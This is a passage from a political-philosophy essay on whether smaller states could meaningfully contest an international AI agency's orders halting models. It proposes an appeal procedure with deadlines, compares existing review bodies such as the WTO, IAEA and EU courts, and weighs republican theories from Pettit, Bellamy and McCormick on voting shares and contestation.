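The agency would probably estimate both p and D itself. It could then justify a halt on almost no evidence by claiming that a model could cause enormous harm. It should have to explain both estimates, and the panel should be able to reject them.

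### A procedure for contesting a halt

These precedents suggest a procedure that could review a halt in less than three weeks. The deadlines are proposals, and negotiators might well choose others.

| Stage | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Before the agency adopts a limit or test | Members comment on the draft, and the agency answers in writing |
| Notice | Within 6 hours of the halt order | The agency informs the developer's government and every member that it knows relies on the model |
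| Reasons | Within 24 hours of the order | The agency gives the rule, the evidence or a summary of it, its estimates of p and D, and why a narrower restriction would not be enough |
| Council vote | Within 96 hours of the order | Affected states speak, and the order lapses unless the council votes to keep it |
| Appeal | Within 10 days of the vote | Any affected member can appeal alone to three independent panellists |
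| New tests | Within 7 days of the appeal | Two laboratories repeat the disputed tests |
| Ruling | Within 14 days of the appeal | The panel upholds, narrows or lifts the order and explains its decision |
| Compensation | Within 60 days of a ruling that the order was wrong | A common fund pays for the losses, without proof of fault |

A state that appealed as soon as the council voted would have a ruling on day 18. At $2 million a day, it would lose at most $36 million. The halt would stay in force until then, but the panel could allow restricted use at once. The agency could not issue the same order again without new evidence. A state could also use the panel to challenge the agency's refusal to halt a dangerous model elsewhere.

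The agency's members would elect a standing list of judges and AI evaluators, and draw a panel of three by lot for each case. People on the list would stay until their successors took office, so that one government could not empty it as the United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body. No panellist could hear a case involving their own government. A wider ban on anyone who had ever served in a national delegation would be harder to apply, because small countries may have few other experts to nominate, as the UNFCCC noted of the Kyoto Protocol.

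Poorer states would need money for evaluators as well as lawyers, so legal aid like that of the Advisory Centre on WTO Law would cover only part of the cost. The agency could pay for both from a fund in its regular budget, even if the state lost, unless the panel found the appeal abusive. The agency should not choose the state's experts or decide which appeals deserve support.

The new tests would require laboratories that the agency does not control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses a network of outside laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student conference. At least two of these laboratories analyse each sample that inspectors send away, and the inspected state may keep a portion. An AI agency could similarly preserve the exact version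 of the model it tested, along with the tasks and settings.

The test-ban treaty goes further in sharing information. All its members have equal access to raw and processed data from the monitoring network, and the organisation pays for a standard range of reports. An AI agency could share most of its test results in the same way, but not instructions for making weapons. Cleared evaluators from several regions could instead examine that material in the agency's laboratories and advise their governments without taking it home. The AI agency's treaty would have to require developers to give the laboratories access to a halted model, or a company could prevent the new tests by refusing to cooperate.

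## Would such channels satisfy the republican demand?

A small state that could get an independent ruling on a halt within three weeks would have better recourse than most states now have against an international body. But it would still be subject to limits written largely by others, and the agency enforcing them could hardly work without the largest AI powers. Whether the state would be free of domination depends on how much the ability to contest decisions can do for a state with little other power.

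### How the existing channels compare

| Channel | Access | Standard | Forum | Effect | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO dispute settlement | Good, but costly | Strong | Independent panels, but no appeal judges | Weak against a large loser | Weak |
| Hearing before the IAEA Board | Good | Vague on non-compliance | The Board judges its own finding | The Board need not change anything | Depends on the Board's majority |
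| IAEA arbitration | Good on paper | Detailed | Independent | Binding, but excludes findings on non-diversion | Strong |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Good for residents, none for governments | Strong | Independent investigators, but the directors decide | An action plan, without compensation | Weak |
| ICJ advisory opinion | Needs a majority in an authorised organ | Usually the body's own treaty | Independent | Usually not binding | A majority can decline to ask |
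| Appeal from the civil-aviation council | Good | Strong | Independent | Strong | Strong |
| Seabed Disputes Chamber | Good | Strong, except on discretion | Independent | Strong | Strong |
| EU annulment action | Good | Strong | Independent | Strong | Strong |
| Security Council sanctions, for the state | None after the decision | Very vague | Accusers may vote | None | None |
| UN Ombudsperson, for listed people | Good, but for one list only | Usable | Fairly independent | Strong | The Council must renew the mandate |
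| Financial Action Task Force | A hearing before listing, but no appeal | Strong | The members, including rivals | Removal only for complying | Weak |
| General Assembly debate after a veto | Automatic, but only after a veto | None fixed | All UN members | Reasons without a remedy | No permanent member can veto it |

Only the civil-aviation appeal, the Seabed Disputes Chamber and the EU's annulment action do well on every criterion. In all three, states wrote the court into the original treaty. The Ombudsperson and the Inspection Panel were later concessions, and they depend on the organs whose decisions they examine.

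None of the three successful procedures reviews a finding that a state may be developing a weapon. An AI agency would make many such findings, so its founders would have to accept review in an area where states have usually refused it.

### What contestation can do without equal power

A small state has very little to offer or threaten in a negotiation with the United States or China, but the size of the other side's economy is not a valid argument in court. Suppose the agency halts a model in Iceland because it broke into 30 percent of the test networks, when the limit is 25 percent. If an American model gets the same result, the agency must halt that one too or explain the difference. Iceland can hold the agency to this even though it cannot pressure Washington.

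*The Republican Core of the Case for Judicial Review* (Hickey, 2018) makes the main republican case for review. It argues that citizens share control of their government only if its institutions bind it to pursue common rather than factional goods in everything it does. A right to challenge decisions helps bind the government in this way, because officials who favour a faction will struggle to defend their decision with reasons that everyone can accept.

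The record gives this some support. Estonia's victory over the European Commission is probably the best evidence, since the Commission fought the case to the end and still had to accept the result. Liberia and Panama also won, but they had the support of the United States, and a republican wants to know whether they would have won without it.

Review can also affect decisions that nobody takes to court. After losing to Estonia in the lower court, the Commission rejected the country's plan again but did not set the limit itself. Other officials presumably take similar care when they expect a challenge, though we have no good way to count the decisions this improves.

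All of this depends on having a fairly precise rule to rely on, which an AI treaty might not contain.

### Review without a share in making the rules

A court that hears Iceland's complaint gives Iceland no part in deciding what the limit should be. The political theorist Richard Bellamy makes a similar objection to courts within democracies. In *Political Constitutionalism* (2007), he argues that judicial review is itself a form of arbitrary rule, because judges are not accountable to the public and so lack an elected politician's incentive to treat people with equal concern. He also thinks review favours privileged minorities over unprivileged ones, and that its focus on individual cases distorts public debate. A short Theopolis Institute essay on the book, also titled *Political Constitutionalism* (2017), quotes him calling the tyranny of the majority "largely mythical".

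Bellamy's worry about privilege fits the international record fairly well. Rich complainants gained more than poor ones when the WTO strengthened its procedure, and the first party to get an order from the Seabed Disputes Chamber was a mining company.

Urbinati (2012), in *Competing for Liberty*, traces the neglect of democracy in this debate to the Roman idea of liberty that Pettit draws on. That idea developed in opposition to democracy as well as monarchy. Republicans who inherit it may therefore be too easily satisfied with protection from rulers, when people could also have a share in ruling.

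Even Pettit's later theory, which demands shared control, may not provide it. In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba argues that Pettit's model of government leaves ordinary citizens without the institutional means to check officials. Suppose a hundred citizens can all write to a legislator, and she reads every letter with equal care. Each citizen has equal influence, but none of them can vote on the law as she can. Dzoba thinks citizens need powers attached to their position as citizens, so that they can affect legislation more directly.

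For smaller states, the gap would be widest when the agency set its general limits. A panel could make sure the agency applied a training limit of 10²⁴ calculations to every member. It probably could not ask why the limit was not 10²⁵, a level that would have let Switzerland train a successor to Apertus of the same size. A limit that applies equally could still suit the states that wrote it, for example if they had trained their own larger models before it took effect. The philosopher Amy Allen, whose chapter Buckinx and colleagues summarise, counts control of an institution's agenda as itself a form of domination.

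Bellamy would replace judicial review with fairer electoral systems and closer scrutiny by parliament, which is a reasonable alternative in a country where everyone has an equal vote. But in Forethought's proposed project, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so there is no equal process for judges to undermine. Removing the court would just leave smaller states with less protection.

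Judges also need not impose their own view of the right outcome, and Hickey says in *A rejoinder to Richard Bellamy* that they would not do so under the kind of review he defends. An AI panel could similarly check whether the agency had given a reason that all members could recognise and had followed it consistently, without choosing the limit itself.

This is a good defence of a court, but it doesn't answer the complaint that smaller states would have no share in making the rules. According to *Non-domination and Political Institutions*, Pettit, Bellamy and the political theorist John McCormick defend three different models of republican democracy. McCormick's is the most useful here, because it gives the weaker side a power of its own instead of a right to ask someone else for help.

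In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), McCormick proposes that the United States create a tribunate of 51 citizens, drawn by lot for a year, with the wealthiest excluded. The tribunes could veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision during their term. An AI agency could similarly draw by lot a group of states without frontier developers. The group could send one rule a year back to the full membership without having to persuade a judge that the rule was unlawful. A large power might still try to buy their votes once it knew which states had been drawn, so the group would have to be big enough to make this expensive.

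Such a group would work better alongside a court than in place of one. It could stop a bad general rule, but it would probably not use its one veto on a mistake that hurt only Iceland. Stuart White, writing for Democratic Audit, likewise thinks democratic reform should draw on both Pettit's concern with contestation and McCormick's concern with oligarchy.

### A right that a strong member can remove

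The United States broke no WTO rule when it stopped the Appellate Body from working. Smaller states therefore had a right of appeal only as long as the United States allowed it, even in the years when it did not interfere. On the republican view, that dependence is itself domination.

A strong member also cannot answer this objection by promising to disable the procedure only for good reasons. Dzoba explains that Pettit now counts power as arbitrary when the people subject to it cannot in fact check it, whether or not each use is morally justified. Even if all the American complaints about the Appellate Body were correct, Antigua still had no control over the power to empty it.

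But no legal right can survive every possible attack. An army could close the courts of a well-run democracy, and it would be odd to conclude that its citizens have no legal protection now. Pettit's definition allows for degrees of domination, so making interference harder reduces domination even if it doesn't end it. His straight-talk test for states also makes an exception for obstacles that nobody could remove even in the long run. A treaty can remove a veto over appointments, though it can't remove the difference in size between the American economy and Antigua's.

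If an AI agency's panellists stayed until their successors took office, and the members paid for the panel's work five years ahead, the United States could no longer disable the panel quietly while keeping its seat and votes. It would have to defy a ruling in public or leave the treaty. Either would have drawbacks for the United States, and other members could prepare a response.

This answers much of the objection for the WTO, but less of it for an AI agency. The other WTO members can keep trading with each other under the rules, as the participants in the interim appeal arrangement have shown. An AI agency without the United States or China would have no authority over many of the projects it was created to control, so either country could win concessions by threatening to leave.

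Some smaller states might have leverage. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are important to making advanced chips and could refuse to supply a state that walked out. European and African governments similarly withheld cooperation when they resisted UN sanctions. But Barbados makes nothing that an AI company needs, so its right of appeal would still depend on stronger states being willing to defend it.

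### When an appeal puts other states at risk

An appeal that stops the agency from acting is close to a veto. Suppose a justified halt affects 50 states and each has a 5 percent chance of appealing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one appeals is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

If every appeal suspended the halt, the agency could almost never stop a dangerous model quickly. Other smaller states would have good reason to object, because many would have no testing laboratory to warn them and few specialists to protect their banks and hospitals. Such a veto would also give one state power over all the others, which is hard to defend as protection against domination.

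Pettit's theory doesn't require such a veto. He thinks states cannot claim the liberty to contribute one-sidedly to global harms such as climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. A state that lets a dangerous model run seems to be in a similar position. It can demand a fair decision on whether the model is dangerous, but it has no right to expose everyone else to the risk while it waits. For grave risks, the calculation of expected harm and loss also favours keeping the halt in force during the appeal.

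Even if a halt stayed in force during the review, the panel could still lift it by mistake. Suppose the panel reviews 90 justified halts and wrongly lifts 2 percent of them. It would release about two dangerous models, and one might be enough to cause a disaster. The panel could reduce this risk by lifting restrictions in stages, which would give the agency time to notice a problem and bring new evidence.

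Review might also prevent disasters if it covered refusals to act. Suppose the agency also ignores ten dangerous models because they belong to powerful members, and appeals by smaller states lead the panel to halt three of them. The panel has then stopped more dangerous models than it released. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Still, an agency that depended on a few leading AI powers could easily be too lenient with them, and a right to challenge its inaction could then make everyone safer.

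A serious risk can justify an emergency order, but it doesn't give the affected states any control over the agency, so expiry dates and compensation would still matter. A country whose hospitals lose access to a model can more easily see this as bad luck if the agency would have treated a large member's model the same way and pays for the loss when the order turns out to be wrong.

### Governments and the people they speak for

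Pettit objects to the domination of a state only for its citizens' sake, so a procedure for governments could work perfectly and still fail to protect those citizens.

A government might appeal against a halt because its police use the model to track opponents. If it won, its people would probably be less free. Or an elected government might not appeal on behalf of hospitals that have lost a useful model, because it is negotiating a trade deal with the model's home country. Citizens can also disagree about what they want, as Nepalis did about the Arun III dam.

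The best reply is that citizens cannot fully control a government that an outside agency controls. Pettit adds in a footnote that international regulation may be essential for national democracy, since only common rules can stop outside powers from dominating a state. The reply is convincing for a democracy but weaker for a dictatorship.

The agency could also give ordinary people their own access. Buckinx and colleagues describe two principles the philosopher James Bohman uses to identify people at risk of domination. One covers everyone subject to an authority, and the other covers everyone its decisions affect, even at a distance. Patients who rely on a halted model might qualify under both. A patients' association could then ask the panel to review the halt, or submit evidence if its government appealed. Villagers can already complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel without their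 government's support.

This would bring problems too. A developer could fund a patients' association and use it to bring a case its government had refused to bring. The panel would need to know who was funding a complaint, and it might have to hear similar complaints together to meet its deadlines. In a repressive country, people might be too frightened to complain at all. A right of appeal for governments can protect these people only from outside power, not from their own state.

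### Why a better deal can still involve domination

Without an agency, smaller states remain exposed to decisions made by Washington, Beijing and a few companies, with no forum for contesting them, as in the model withdrawal of June 2026. An agency that gave reasons and let affected states speak before a vote would improve on this.

A small state might sensibly join an agency that dominates it because its position outside would be worse. Similarly, a slave whom a cruel master sells to a kind one is better off and may be glad of the change, but he still lives at someone else's mercy. Buchanan and Keohane would count the benefits of joining in the agency's favour, but for a republican those benefits do not settle whether the state has any control.

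The comparison can mislead in another way, because the founders of an agency partly decide how bad the alternative is. If a small state's position scores 50 without an agency and 40 inside one that offers no appeal, the state should stay out. If the founders then cut off chip sales to non-members, its position outside might fall to 20, and joining would become the better choice even though the agency had not improved. The founders would have made it attractive with a threat, which is a form of interference on Pettit's definition. There may be a good safety reason for restricting chips to members, as MIRI argues, but the state's decision to join would then be very weak evidence that it finds the agency acceptable.

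An agency could also take away a protection smaller states have now. A tax office that loses an American model may be able to switch to a Chinese or European one. If a single agency controlled all the most advanced models, a mistaken halt could remove every substitute at once. The agency would then have more power over the tax office than any one government has today, so its member states would need stronger ways to contest its decisions.

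### Three readings of the demand

Republicans can mean different things when they say that smaller states must be able to contest an agency's decisions. They may want only reasons and a hearing, or they may want review whose rulings bind the agency, or a real share in control. Each would need different treaty provisions.

If reasons and a hearing are enough, the agency must tell a state what it plans to do, disclose as much evidence as it safely can, hear the state before voting and answer its objections in writing. The state would need a right to attend the board when its case came up, but not a permanent seat. The philosopher Rainer Forst, whose view Buckinx and colleagues describe, thinks people are dominated if they live under rules that no institution has to justify to them. A hearing would help, but Forst asks for more, because he thinks free people must also make their own laws.

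The Financial Action Task Force already hears a country before listing it, and permanent members of the Security Council have so far explained their vetoes. Large AI powers might accept similar duties with little resistance. But an agency could listen carefully to every objection and still decide however it liked. A hearing alone therefore cannot satisfy Pettit, who holds that a master dominates the people under him even if he explains his orders.

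Enforceable review would require compulsory jurisdiction, so that a single state could start a case and the agency could not refuse to take part. Judges would have to come from a list that no single member could block, and the agency would have to obey their rulings. Pettit's *International Representation by State-independent Bodies* lists similar ways to control an international body without giving people representatives on it, including constitutional limits, strict appointment procedures, decisions based on public-interest reasons, and independent monitoring and audits.

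The treaty should also limit emergency powers by listing what the Director-General may do alone and letting the panel check whether there really was an emergency. Expiry dates would stop temporary orders from continuing by default. Without these limits, the agency could avoid review by calling everything urgent.

Bohman describes a form of domination in which others deny someone's standing as a knower. A government without an AI laboratory could face this if the agency dismissed its objections as uninformed. This is another reason to give such governments access to independent evaluators.

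With these arrangements in place, the agency would largely meet the demand of Pettit's *Republicanism* that people be able to challenge decisions effectively. The Seabed Disputes Chamber and the EU's courts show that states can agree to most of these arrangements, though they have not yet done so for decisions about dangerous weapons. Smaller states could hold the agency to its rules but would still have little say in writing them.

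In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit asks for shared control, which is much harder to achieve. A seat on the board may contribute very little to it. If every share voted in Forethought's project, the United States could decide every ordinary vote alone, and the other members would have no voting power. Capping its share of the votes below half would prevent this. For decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, the cap would have to be below a third to keep the United States from blocking them alone.

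Coalition rights would give smaller states some power even without large shares. A quarter of the members could demand a legal opinion before a vote, as they can in the Seabed Authority's Assembly. Changes to the training limits could also require a majority of the states without frontier developers. Buckinx and colleagues report that Forst doubts whether Pettit's coalitions of weaker states would be enough, given how power works in transnational institutions. Written rights would strengthen these coalitions, but a large power could still pressure their members one at a time.

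The general limits could also have expiry dates, which would force the leading powers to win smaller states' support every few years. If the members failed to agree on new limits, the old ones should stay in effect while they negotiated. Otherwise a small group could remove all controls on dangerous AI by refusing to vote, which would be another kind of domination.

An equal share in control has no obvious meaning for states. One vote each would give Nauru's 12,000 people as much say as India's 1.4 billion. Votes by population would leave Nauru with almost none and give India and China together more than a third. Forethought divides its reserved profits half equally and half by population, and an agency could do the same with votes. Nauru would then have far more influence than its population would give it, but it would still need the panel when the other members outvoted it. Dzoba quotes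 Pettit as saying that there may be a better and perhaps radically different model than his own, even for a single country.
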